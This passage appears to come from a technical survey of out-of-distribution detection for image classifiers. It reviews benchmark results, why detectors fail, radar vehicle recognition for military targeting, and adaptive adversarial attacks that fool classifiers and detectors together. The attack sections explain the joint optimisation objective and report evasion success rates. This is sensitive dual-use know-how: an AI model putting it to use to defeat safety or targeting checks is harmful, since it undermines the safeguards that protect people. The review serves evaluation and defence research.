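T is a small constant, often 0.01, that magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose an image of a combine harvester has a similarity of 0.25 to "truck" and 0.28 to the negative word "tractor", and the other words are much less similar. With T = 0.01, the exponential for "tractor" is about 20 times as large as the one for "truck", so the class names receive only 5% of the total and the unfamiliarity score is 0.95. The negative words provide a "none of these" option that an ordinary classifier lacks, but only if one of them matches the unfamiliar object well enough.

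*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector of this kind built on CLIP. When the familiar classes were those of CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.918 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 1.000 on handwritten digits. When they were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, a hand-picked collection of photographs from other classes. The NINCO result is no better than what the best scoring methods achieve with ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

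CLIP's training data also change what the test measures. CLIP was trained on a vast range of captioned pictures, so an object missing from the list of class names may still have appeared in its training data. This broad training helps with photographs of vehicles, which are common online, but it may help much less with radar images, which few people post with useful captions.

### Current results

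OpenOOD's standard ImageNet test uses two near-OOD collections, NINCO and SSB-Hard, and three far-OOD collections of nature photographs, textures and assorted objects. All five contain classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the collections into near and far by how hard they were to detect, because ImageNet's classes are too varied for a clear division by meaning. In these results, "near-OOD" therefore means "hard to detect" more than "similar to a known class".

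The table averages Gursoy and Mansard's 2026 results over two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). ViM combines features with raw scores, and CADRef measures how an image's features differ from those of its predicted class. The last column gives each score's average near-OOD result on the network where it performed worst.

| Score | Evidence | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near, worst network |
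|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | 0.772 | 0.873 | 0.735 |
| Energy | Outputs | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.624 |
| GEN | Outputs | 0.803 | 0.921 | 0.763 |
| SCALE | Adjusted features, then energy | 0.737 | 0.851 | 0.589 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 0.750 | 0.919 | 0.711 |
| ViM | Features and outputs | 0.771 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| CADRef | Features | 0.799 | 0.943 | 0.781 |

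Of the 15 existing scores compared, GEN did best on near-OOD images and CADRef did best on far-OOD images. But GEN ranked a near-OOD image as more unfamiliar than an ordinary one only about 80% of the time. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between these two scores. GEN's near-OOD AUROC, which measures how often it ranks such a pair correctly, was 0.763 on ViT-B/16 and 0.892 on RegNet.

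A score chosen from tests on one network may work poorly on another. SCALE was the best of the 15 scores on ResNet-50, with 0.814 for near-OOD images and 0.965 for far-OOD images, but it fell to 0.589 and 0.750 on ViT-B/16. In the earlier 2024 benchmark, ASH was the best score applied to a standard ResNet-50, with 0.782 and 0.957. Training the network on images altered with AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD result to 0.822, so near-OOD detection on this network has improved little since.

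On smaller image collections, *RankOOD* compares scores that need no retraining with methods that change training. It averages results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet subset. On near-OOD images, outlier exposure scored highest at 0.893, compared with 0.854 for *RankOOD*'s own method and 0.844 for GEN, the best score that needs no retraining. On far-OOD images, G-ODIN, which changes the classifier's final layer and trains without outliers, scored highest at 0.912, compared with 0.895 for nearest neighbours and 0.888 for outlier exposure.

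Tests on specialised images may indicate how well a detector would work with military sensors better than tests on internet photographs do. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 existing scores and PRISM on ordinary photographs, medical images and pictures from industrial sorting machines. The AUROC averages below include some extremely unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet network, so they are not comparable with the figures in the previous table.

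| Score | Photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Energy | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

Scores based on features did much better than scores based on outputs in the two specialised fields. Feature-based scores are therefore a sensible starting point for radar or thermal images, though neither field involves such sensors. One detector that combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers scored 0.984 on the medical images, even better than PRISM, but it scored only 0.544 on ImageNet. Its developers have to use sample outliers to set each layer's weight, and the best weights changed with the outliers.

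PRISM's averages are high largely because it scores well on very unfamiliar images. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, it scored 0.741, below the 0.803 of maximum softmax probability. On SSB-Hard, it scored 0.688, while relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.755. At a 5% false alarm rate, PRISM missed 83% of the SSB-Hard images and relative Mahalanobis distance missed 71%. An unknown truck seen by a familiar sensor is also a near-OOD input.

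The way a developer trains the classifier can also reverse the ranking of the scores. In OpenOOD v1.5, Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.554 for near-OOD images and 0.743 for far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues report an average of 0.898 for the same score and network design. Their average includes extremely unfamiliar images, but even a perfect result on those would have raised the OpenOOD average only to 0.77. The gap is probably due to their using a newer version of ResNet-50 that was trained differently. On that version, the energy score averaged 0.417, which is worse than guessing. A developer therefore has to test a score on the exact network that will use it.

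OpenOOD's standard test also counts only new classes as unfamiliar. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of known classes and counted them as ordinary, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors. Many of the inputs the detectors flagged were familiar objects with a new appearance. A developer therefore has to decide which changes in appearance count as ordinary before setting the threshold.

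### Finding objects in a scene

Each image in these benchmarks has one label, but in a larger scene, a system may never draw a box around an unfamiliar object. Li, Kang and colleagues distinguish between unfamiliar objects that a system misclassifies and those it ignores. An OOD detector that scores boxes can catch only the misclassified objects.

If the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores only the objects that the object detector has boxed, the system's overall detection rate is the product of the two detectors' rates. For example, if the object detector boxes 60% of unknown vehicles and the OOD detector flags 70% of those boxes, the system flags only 42% of the unknown vehicles. An AUROC calculated from the boxes alone would leave out the 40% of unknown vehicles that the object detector missed.

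Training can make this loss worse. Developers label the objects they care about, and the object detector learns to treat everything else as background. If the training images contain unlabelled tractors, the object detector learns to ignore them, and it may then ignore a military vehicle that resembles a tractor.

If a scene contains 20 ordinary vehicles and each vehicle's box has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the scene is 64%. The developer should set the threshold using boxes that the object detector produced, which are often badly placed or contain only part of a vehicle. Carefully drawn boxes would give ordinary vehicles unrealistically low unfamiliarity scores.

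A system can score every pixel or small region instead of relying on boxes, which produces a map of unfamiliar areas. The map could reveal an object that the object detector missed, but it can also include shadows, smoke and unusual ground. Developers can instead train the object detector to propose boxes around anything that looks like a separate object, whatever its class, and lower the confidence a box needs before the OOD detector examines it. Both changes give the OOD detector more to examine, and so more chances to raise a false alarm.

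Lidar complicates the task further. A distant vehicle may produce only a few points, and the same vehicle looks different from another side or when partly hidden. Li, Kang and colleagues note that this variation makes it harder to draw a clear boundary around what is familiar. But lidar also measures an object's size and shape directly, so a detector could flag a supposed truck that is only a metre long, even if its camera image looks ordinary.

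## Where detectors fail without an adversary

An OOD detector may miss an unknown truck even if no one has disguised it. Li and colleagues doubt that better scoring formulas will fix this. They argue that common detectors measure either a classifier's uncertainty about the label or the distance between features, and that an input from outside the training distribution can score normally on both.

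### Uncertain labels and missing features

A familiar image can leave a classifier very uncertain. Many photographs in ImageNet show objects from several of its classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the classifier's outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A targeting system might have similar trouble telling a familiar truck parked against a familiar car from an unfamiliar object.

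A classifier can also be highly confident about an unfamiliar image. One small network, trained to distinguish cars from trucks, confidently labelled many images of dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for them were distributed almost exactly like those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups. Larger networks make similar errors. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average.

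Detectors based on feature distance have a different weakness. Training a network to classify images favors features that separate the known classes from one another, but does not directly train it to separate them from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new images correctly. Cats differ from airplanes and trucks in so many ways that the network could tell them apart without learning the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

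This example is extreme because the network had only three classes to tell apart. A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions, and some of them may also help distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

### How much the features could reveal

Li and colleagues tested how much ImageNet networks learn about unfamiliar objects, using the features of two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For each network and each collection of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on these features to separate ordinary images from unfamiliar ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector does not get examples of the unfamiliar images it will face. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate new images of the two kinds.

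The researchers treat the oracle's remaining error as a limit for every detector that uses the same features. This is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and divides the feature space with one flat boundary. A detector with a curved boundary, such as one based on nearest neighbours, could in principle do better. But the oracle's access to unfamiliar examples is such a large advantage that its errors are still strong evidence that the features lack information.

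Real detectors performed worse than the oracle, partly because they used too many features. The Mahalanobis distance combines hundreds of features, most of which may be irrelevant to a particular kind of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the features of ordinary and unfamiliar images varied, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the vision transformers.

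A developer needs examples of the unfamiliar images to make this choice, and a choice that improves detection of one kind may worsen detection of another. On one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that collection but worsened it on textures and nature photographs. An army that tuned its detector on captured tanks could make it worse at flagging an unknown missile launcher.

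### Larger models and sample outliers

Larger models reduce these errors, but slowly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, maximum softmax probability missed 83% of the ImageNet-OOD images on ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% on the largest model in the study, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. The oracle's error on that model was above 5%, and the best practical score still performed much worse than the oracle.

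Part of the apparent benefit of more training data comes from how researchers build the tests. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting these images, although their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. They had already learned from the images that the test uses as unfamiliar examples. Such training would help with a vehicle the enemy has paraded in public, but not with one that nobody has photographed.

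More training data can even weaken some detectors. One approach measures how much the predictions of several plausible versions of a model differ, on the theory that they will differ most on unfamiliar inputs. As the ordinary training data grow, fewer versions remain plausible, so the predictions differ less on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection worsened as they added training data.

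Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, improved detection of most collections of new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance. This matters for targeting because a network trained this way may fail to recognise a known truck in new paint.

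Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in it but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### When unfamiliar images seem more probable

Generative models can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they estimate p(x), the probability density of an input under the training distribution. In the classic example, researchers train such a model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then test it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The model often assigns higher probability density to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

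*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle et al., 2026) compares results for several models of this kind. A score that combined the likelihoods of several models trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.143 on SVHN, a set of house-number images. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN when trained on celebrity faces, so it scored a house number as more familiar than a face about nine times out of ten.

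One reason is that these models can learn more about neighbouring pixels than about objects. House numbers tend to have large, smooth areas where each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. Li and colleagues found a related problem in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The model often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures absent from its training data, so their reconstruction error would have been too small to flag them as unfamiliar.

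Another explanation applies even to a perfectly accurate model. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a chance of less than 1 in 10²². Any particular sequence with around 60 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that the tosses will almost always produce one. Mathematicians call this group of sequences the typical set. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would rank 100 heads as the least suspicious result.

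Images have thousands of pixel values, so a smooth image may have a higher probability density than any ordinary photograph and still almost never occur. A typicality test therefore flags images whose density is unusually high or unusually low. In the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues, such a test raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN to 0.870. The AUROC was only 0.548 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other everyday objects.

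The result also depends on what the test measures. Counting heads would flag the sequence of 100 heads but not 60 heads followed by 40 tails. Li and colleagues make the same point with random numbers and conclude that the choice of measure can be arbitrary.

They also have a more basic objection, which is that p(x) is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar increases with the ratio

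p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | ordinary)

and a model of ordinary data supplies only the lower part. Suppose the inputs are single numbers. Ordinary ones follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary numbers rates an input as more unfamiliar the farther it lies from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 reaches 0.92, because it rates larger numbers as more unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar numbers are usually larger. But a developer would have to know where the unfamiliar numbers lie to prefer the wrong model.

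### How far the argument goes

Detectors can still be useful if what they measure correlates with unfamiliarity. On OpenOOD's ImageNet test, the better detection scores have an AUROC above 0.9 for far-OOD images and about 0.8 for near-OOD images. That is enough to catch many inputs that differ greatly from the training data, such as those from a broken sensor or a completely new kind of scene, but it is much less dependable for spotting an unknown type of truck among known ones.

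Outside information, such as words for things other than the known classes, can improve detection considerably. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares detectors that match images with words. MCM, which uses only the names of the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.601 for near-OOD images and 0.848 for far-OOD images. NegLabel, which adds 10,000 words for other things, reached 0.752 and 0.949. *TINS* (2026), a newer detector that also uses outside words, scored 0.999 on a collection of nature photographs but only 0.814 on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD collection.

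Developers may also have a few real examples of what they want to flag. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector that can use however many sample outliers are available, and gives detecting faulty machines by their sound as an example of where this would help. These successes don't contradict Li and colleagues' argument, because the words and sample outliers supply information that the ordinary training data lack.

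Some apparent detector failures are errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. It was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar, but the model's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of image collections raised an alarm for only one, which Balachandran attributes to the pair being genuinely difficult.

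The corrected tests still support Li and colleagues' main argument. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on both ordinary and unfamiliar examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. The gap varied widely. For memos, the classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.937. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88, while every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The model's features contained most of the information needed to distinguish these posts, but the detectors had no way to select it.

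### Unknown vehicles in radar images

Public tests on aerial photographs of military vehicles are hard to find, so most of the evidence about unknown targets comes from radar. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a small network on some of the ten vehicles in MSTAR, using a quarter of the usual training images, and treated the other vehicles as unknown. The table gives AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance and for their variant, which first subtracts the features of training images from those of the new image.

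| Vehicles left out of training | Mahalanobis distance | Lee and Kim's variant |
|---|---:|---:|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.910 | 0.869 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.449 | 0.631 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.716 | 0.811 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.463 | 0.871 |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 0.918 | 0.944 |

The first two rows divide the same ten vehicles into the same two halves but swap which half is unknown. With that swap, the Mahalanobis detector went from good to worse than guessing. At the threshold Lee and Kim chose, it accepted about 85% of the known vehicles in both cases, but it flagged 80% of the unknown ones in the first case and 9% in the second. The variant was more consistent, though its weakest result was still poor.

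The number of training images affected the threshold just as strongly. For the division in the first row, Lee and Kim also trained the network on all the available images of the known vehicles. The AUROC rose slightly to 0.929, but the detector flagged only 9% of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the images, it flagged all the unknown vehicles and 98% of the known ones. Lee and Kim set each threshold at the highest score among the training images. A threshold from held-out images might have been more stable.

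These 2024 results come from a small network. A newer study by Rainey and colleagues shows that a detector can also flag many images that the classifier handles well. They trained four networks on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, and set the nearest-neighbour detector's threshold to flag 1% of such images. On images without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92%, depending on the network, even though the networks classified at least 91% of them correctly.

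The detector flagged 16% to 32% of real radar images of the same ten vehicles from similar angles. The networks were less accurate on flagged images, labeling 52% to 78% of them correctly, compared with 76% to 92% of the others. But an analyst who checked every flagged image would have found most of the labels correct. On images from the much steeper angle, the network with the most images flagged (96%) was also the most accurate of the four (81%). Rainey and colleagues conclude that this detector cannot substitute for measuring accuracy.

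### Finding any target at all

Other radar studies treat empty scenes as ordinary and any target as out-of-distribution. *Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) uses MSTAR this way to test whether a detector can tell that a target is present. In *GEPC*, the ordinary images show only sea, and the unfamiliar ones contain ships or their wakes. GEPC uses a diffusion model trained on photographs and not on radar images, and its maps of unusual areas highlight the ships. A detector that can find a ship against open water may still fail to distinguish an unknown ship from a known one.

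*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned detector with established statistical ones on two recordings of sea echoes from the South African coast. The learned detector was a type of autoencoder trained on echoes without targets, and its reconstruction error served as the score. All the detectors had a false alarm rate of 1%.

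On the unprocessed recordings, the learned detector needed stronger target echoes than the best statistical detector to find the same share of targets. It improved after the researchers adjusted each signal for the strength and correlation of the echoes around it, and combining the two detectors then gave the best results. On one recording, the combination found about 80% of targets at a signal-to-noise ratio 1 to 2 decibels lower than the best statistical detector needed, meaning the echoes could be roughly 20% to 37% weaker. Learned detection was therefore most useful when added to a good physical and statistical model of the sea.

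### What MSTAR can and cannot show

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still use MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s. MSTAR contains 14,557 images of ten vehicle types. Most of the public images were taken at the same grassy site, looking down at 15° or 17°, with the vehicle in the centre. Networks now classify about 99% of the standard test images correctly.

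By swapping the known and unknown halves of the vehicles, Lee and Kim proved that a detector's performance can depend heavily on which vehicles are unknown, and even a small dataset is enough to show this. Success under such easy conditions is much less informative than failure, because Lee and Kim tested only three of the 252 ways to choose five unknown types from ten vehicles, and no set includes the many vehicles that MSTAR lacks.

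MSTAR also makes it difficult to tell whether a detector is responding to the vehicle or to the ground around it. Shaya's networks could usually identify the vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, so the ground must differ from one vehicle type to another. Leaving a vehicle type out of training therefore also leaves out its ground. A detector might flag the vehicle because of the ground, then miss the same vehicle when it is parked where a known one stood. Researchers could check this by testing the detector on images with the vehicle blanked out and on images that show only the vehicle.

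The dataset is also too small to measure very low false alarm rates. Lee and Kim's first test had 1,825 images of known vehicles, which provide less evidence than 1,825 independent images would, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. The images also come from one site, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms in a town or a forest.

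Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR, the source of Shaya's images of 40 vehicle types, to replace MSTAR. It covers five kinds of scene and, by their count, has 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this total includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375 images from the public release. The standard test splits the images at random, so nearly identical views of a vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets.

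The background problem also remains. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network still identified 63.3% of the standard test images, where guessing would give 2.5%. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, identified 67.5%. ATRNet-STAR's separate test on new scenes is a better basis for measuring false alarms, because a detector has to accept known vehicles on ground absent from its training data. But all 40 vehicle types are civilian, so the dataset cannot be used to test how well a detector would distinguish an unknown tank from a known one.

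## Attackers who know about the detector

The detector failures described so far were accidental, such as dogs producing the same features as cats and some of MSTAR's vehicles resembling others. An adaptive attacker looks for such failures deliberately and designs each deception to fool both the classifier and the OOD detector.

### One search with two aims

The attacker needs an input x′ that makes the model give the wanted output and also keeps the unfamiliarity score S(x′) below the detector's threshold. A computer can search for both at once by minimising a weighted sum:

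L(x′) + λ × S(x′)

Here L(x′) is a penalty that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, such as −log of the probability of the label "truck". The weight λ controls how much the detector's score counts. If λ is zero, the detector's score has no effect on the attack. If λ is very large, the search tends to produce an input that looks ordinary to the detector but no longer fools the classifier. The attacker usually also limits the change to the input, for example by changing each pixel value by at most 4 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum, a limit written as 4/255.

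The search is efficient because most unfamiliarity scores change smoothly as the image changes. The calculus that developers use to train a network also gives the gradient of the score, a list of numbers g₁ to gₙ that measure how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. For a small change d,

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + ... + gₙdₙ

If no value may change by more than ε, the score falls most when the attacker lowers every value with a positive g by ε and raises every value with a negative g by ε. The score then falls by about ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + ... + |gₙ|).

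Suppose a colour image has 224 × 224 pixels, and so 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average size of g is 0.002 and ε is 4/255, the score falls by about 4.7, although each value barely changes. In the earlier energy detector example, the flagged image had an energy of −2 and the threshold was −5, so this fall would be more than enough for the detector to accept the image.

The two aims can conflict, but usually not completely. If the attacker scales the gradients of L and S to the same length and steps against their sum, a small enough step reduces both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which is very unlikely with thousands of pixel values. The search can still stall before the score passes the threshold. If the detector includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of that step when calculating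 the gradient.

### Ten detectors broken in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors looked for adversarial examples rather than new classes of object, but an attacker can approach both kinds of detector in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner evaluated ten detectors and considered three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its type and how its developers had trained it but not its parameters or exact training data. Even against the unaware attacker, six detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. Attacks tailored to each detector defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

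One of the ten was a second network trained to separate ordinary images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it recognised attacked images with 98% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of it. The tailored attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the attacker had to increase the change by less than 5% to evade the detector.

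The obvious objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so a failed attack may mean only that the tester searched badly. The objective needs a weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Probabilities can change by several orders of magnitude during the search, so a weight that works at the start may be useless later. Carlini and Wagner used raw scores, which vary much less. When the detector was a second network, they merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class for "adversarial", then searched for an image that the function put in the class the attacker wanted.

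Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

### Images that only the model recognises

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that changes an image greatly while preserving its label, whereas an ordinary adversarial example alters the label with a small change. The attack raises the network's confidence in the correct label while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At a distance of 16, the change is about as large as the content of the image, and the object is lost in coloured noise.

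The main experiments used a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The network kept the original label with almost 100% confidence at every distance. Borji then tested three OOD detectors, each with a threshold that flagged 5% of held-out ordinary images, and asked five people to identify the objects or choose "cannot tell".

| Minimum distance from the original | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
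| People who named the object correctly | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| Flagged by maximum softmax probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by energy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The softmax and energy detectors flagged fewer of these images than of ordinary ones because both use the network's confidence, which the attack had raised. The Mahalanobis detector flagged every image, even at a distance of 1, when people could still recognise most of the objects. It was evidently responding to the attack's effect on the network's features rather than to the object's disappearance. A nearest-neighbour detector that compared the angles between features flagged none of the images, so using features was not enough in itself.

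Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by λ, to the attack's objective. At a distance of about 12 and a λ of only 0.001, the share of images flagged fell from 100% to 0%, and the network still gave every image its original label. The attack's success rate stayed at or above 99% up to a λ of 0.02, but fell to 77% at 0.05 and 16% at 0.1, where the detector's score counted too heavily.

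The same images evaded a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji fitted to separate data. Borji concludes that the attacker needs to know only that such a detector is in use, not its parameters. But both detectors used features from the same network, which the attacker could fully access. The experiment shows that keeping the detector's parameters secret gives little protection once the attacker has the classifier.

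The attack could also evade a detector added at an earlier layer. When it targeted only the last layer's features, the earlier detector flagged 22% of the images. When it targeted both layers, the earlier detector flagged none. The attack also evaded the detector on a network that Borji had trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples.

The human evidence is limited to 260 judgements by five participants, with only 12 to 23 for each level of change. Chance is unlikely to explain the steep fall in their accuracy, but the sample was too small to establish whether the altered images were easier or harder to recognise than images with an equal amount of random noise. Borji also used a second network as a stand-in for people. It identified 48.5% of the most heavily altered images and 14.5% of those with equal random noise, so the attack left some information about the object in the image.

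The results for adaptive attacks come from small CIFAR-10 photographs, and the ImageNet-scale tests covered only ten ImageNet classes. The Mahalanobis detector was also weaker on a small vision transformer, where it flagged at most 50% of the images before attackers adapted to it and almost none afterwards.

The altered photographs transferred poorly between networks. A second network gave the original label to about 97% of altered handwritten digits, but only 36% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% of altered ImageNet photographs. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. An enemy who wanted to paint a meaningless pattern that software would label "truck" might therefore need the actual classifier. Even then, a person who checked the image would see no truck.

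### Tests of many detectors, 2022 to 2024

Other studies have found results similar to Borji's for the Mahalanobis distance. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues directly attacked a range of OOD detectors, including several designed to withstand attack. They took the ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other collections. With changes of up to 8/255, almost all the detectors did worse than guessing.

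Some of these detectors looked robust in earlier tests because the testers attacked the classifier instead of the detector. For others, the testers used changes as small as 1/255 or attacked only the unfamiliar images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also proposed a detector trained to resist attacks, which did better than the rest.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested a case that is easier for the defender. They attacked only the classifier, then checked whether any of 16 detectors flagged the altered images. The table gives AUROC for five of them on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. PGD takes many small steps towards an error and FGSM takes a single step; both could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Masked PGD can change the pixels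 in a 60 × 60 square by any amount, much like a digitally inserted patch.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

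An AUROC of 0.001 means that the energy detector ranked nearly every attacked image as more familiar than an ordinary one. The attack had not targeted the detector. A likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label after the classifier has made the error, which also lowers the energy score. DeepFool stops close to the point where the label changes, so the classifier's confidence stays lower and the attacked images are easier to detect.

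The Mahalanobis distance looks excellent at detecting PGD attacks but useless against DeepFool, so a developer who tested it on only one of them could reach either conclusion. Its success against PGD also depends on the attacker not trying to lower the distance.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Gursoy and Mansard tried this against their own detector, TriScore. It combines energy with two other signals: how close an image seems to be to getting a different label, and how much the classifier's probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. An attack that preserves one signal may disturb another. Against ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four ImageNet networks, although the averages were only 0.62 to 0.72.

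In the adaptive test, the attacker had full access to the network and the detector, and could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector also accepted, at a 5% false alarm rate. The attack scaled the two gradients to the same length before applying λ.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
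|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

At the best weight for each network, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Combining three signals did not prevent this, because the attacker could lower them together. The same images passed five simpler detectors, including maximum softmax probability and energy, at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted any of them. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to this kind of attacker.

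Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, gave the attacker slightly less information. Their detectors compare an image's features with those of a random batch of ordinary images. The attacker knew the vision-language model, the type of detector, its score and how the developers set the threshold, but had to use a different batch. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

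On tests that match photographs with captions, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00 against most of the original attacks, but between 0.50 and 0.74 against adaptive attacks. Another detector, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.95. On several models, the nearest-neighbour detector performed close to chance against adaptive attacks, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the method robust.

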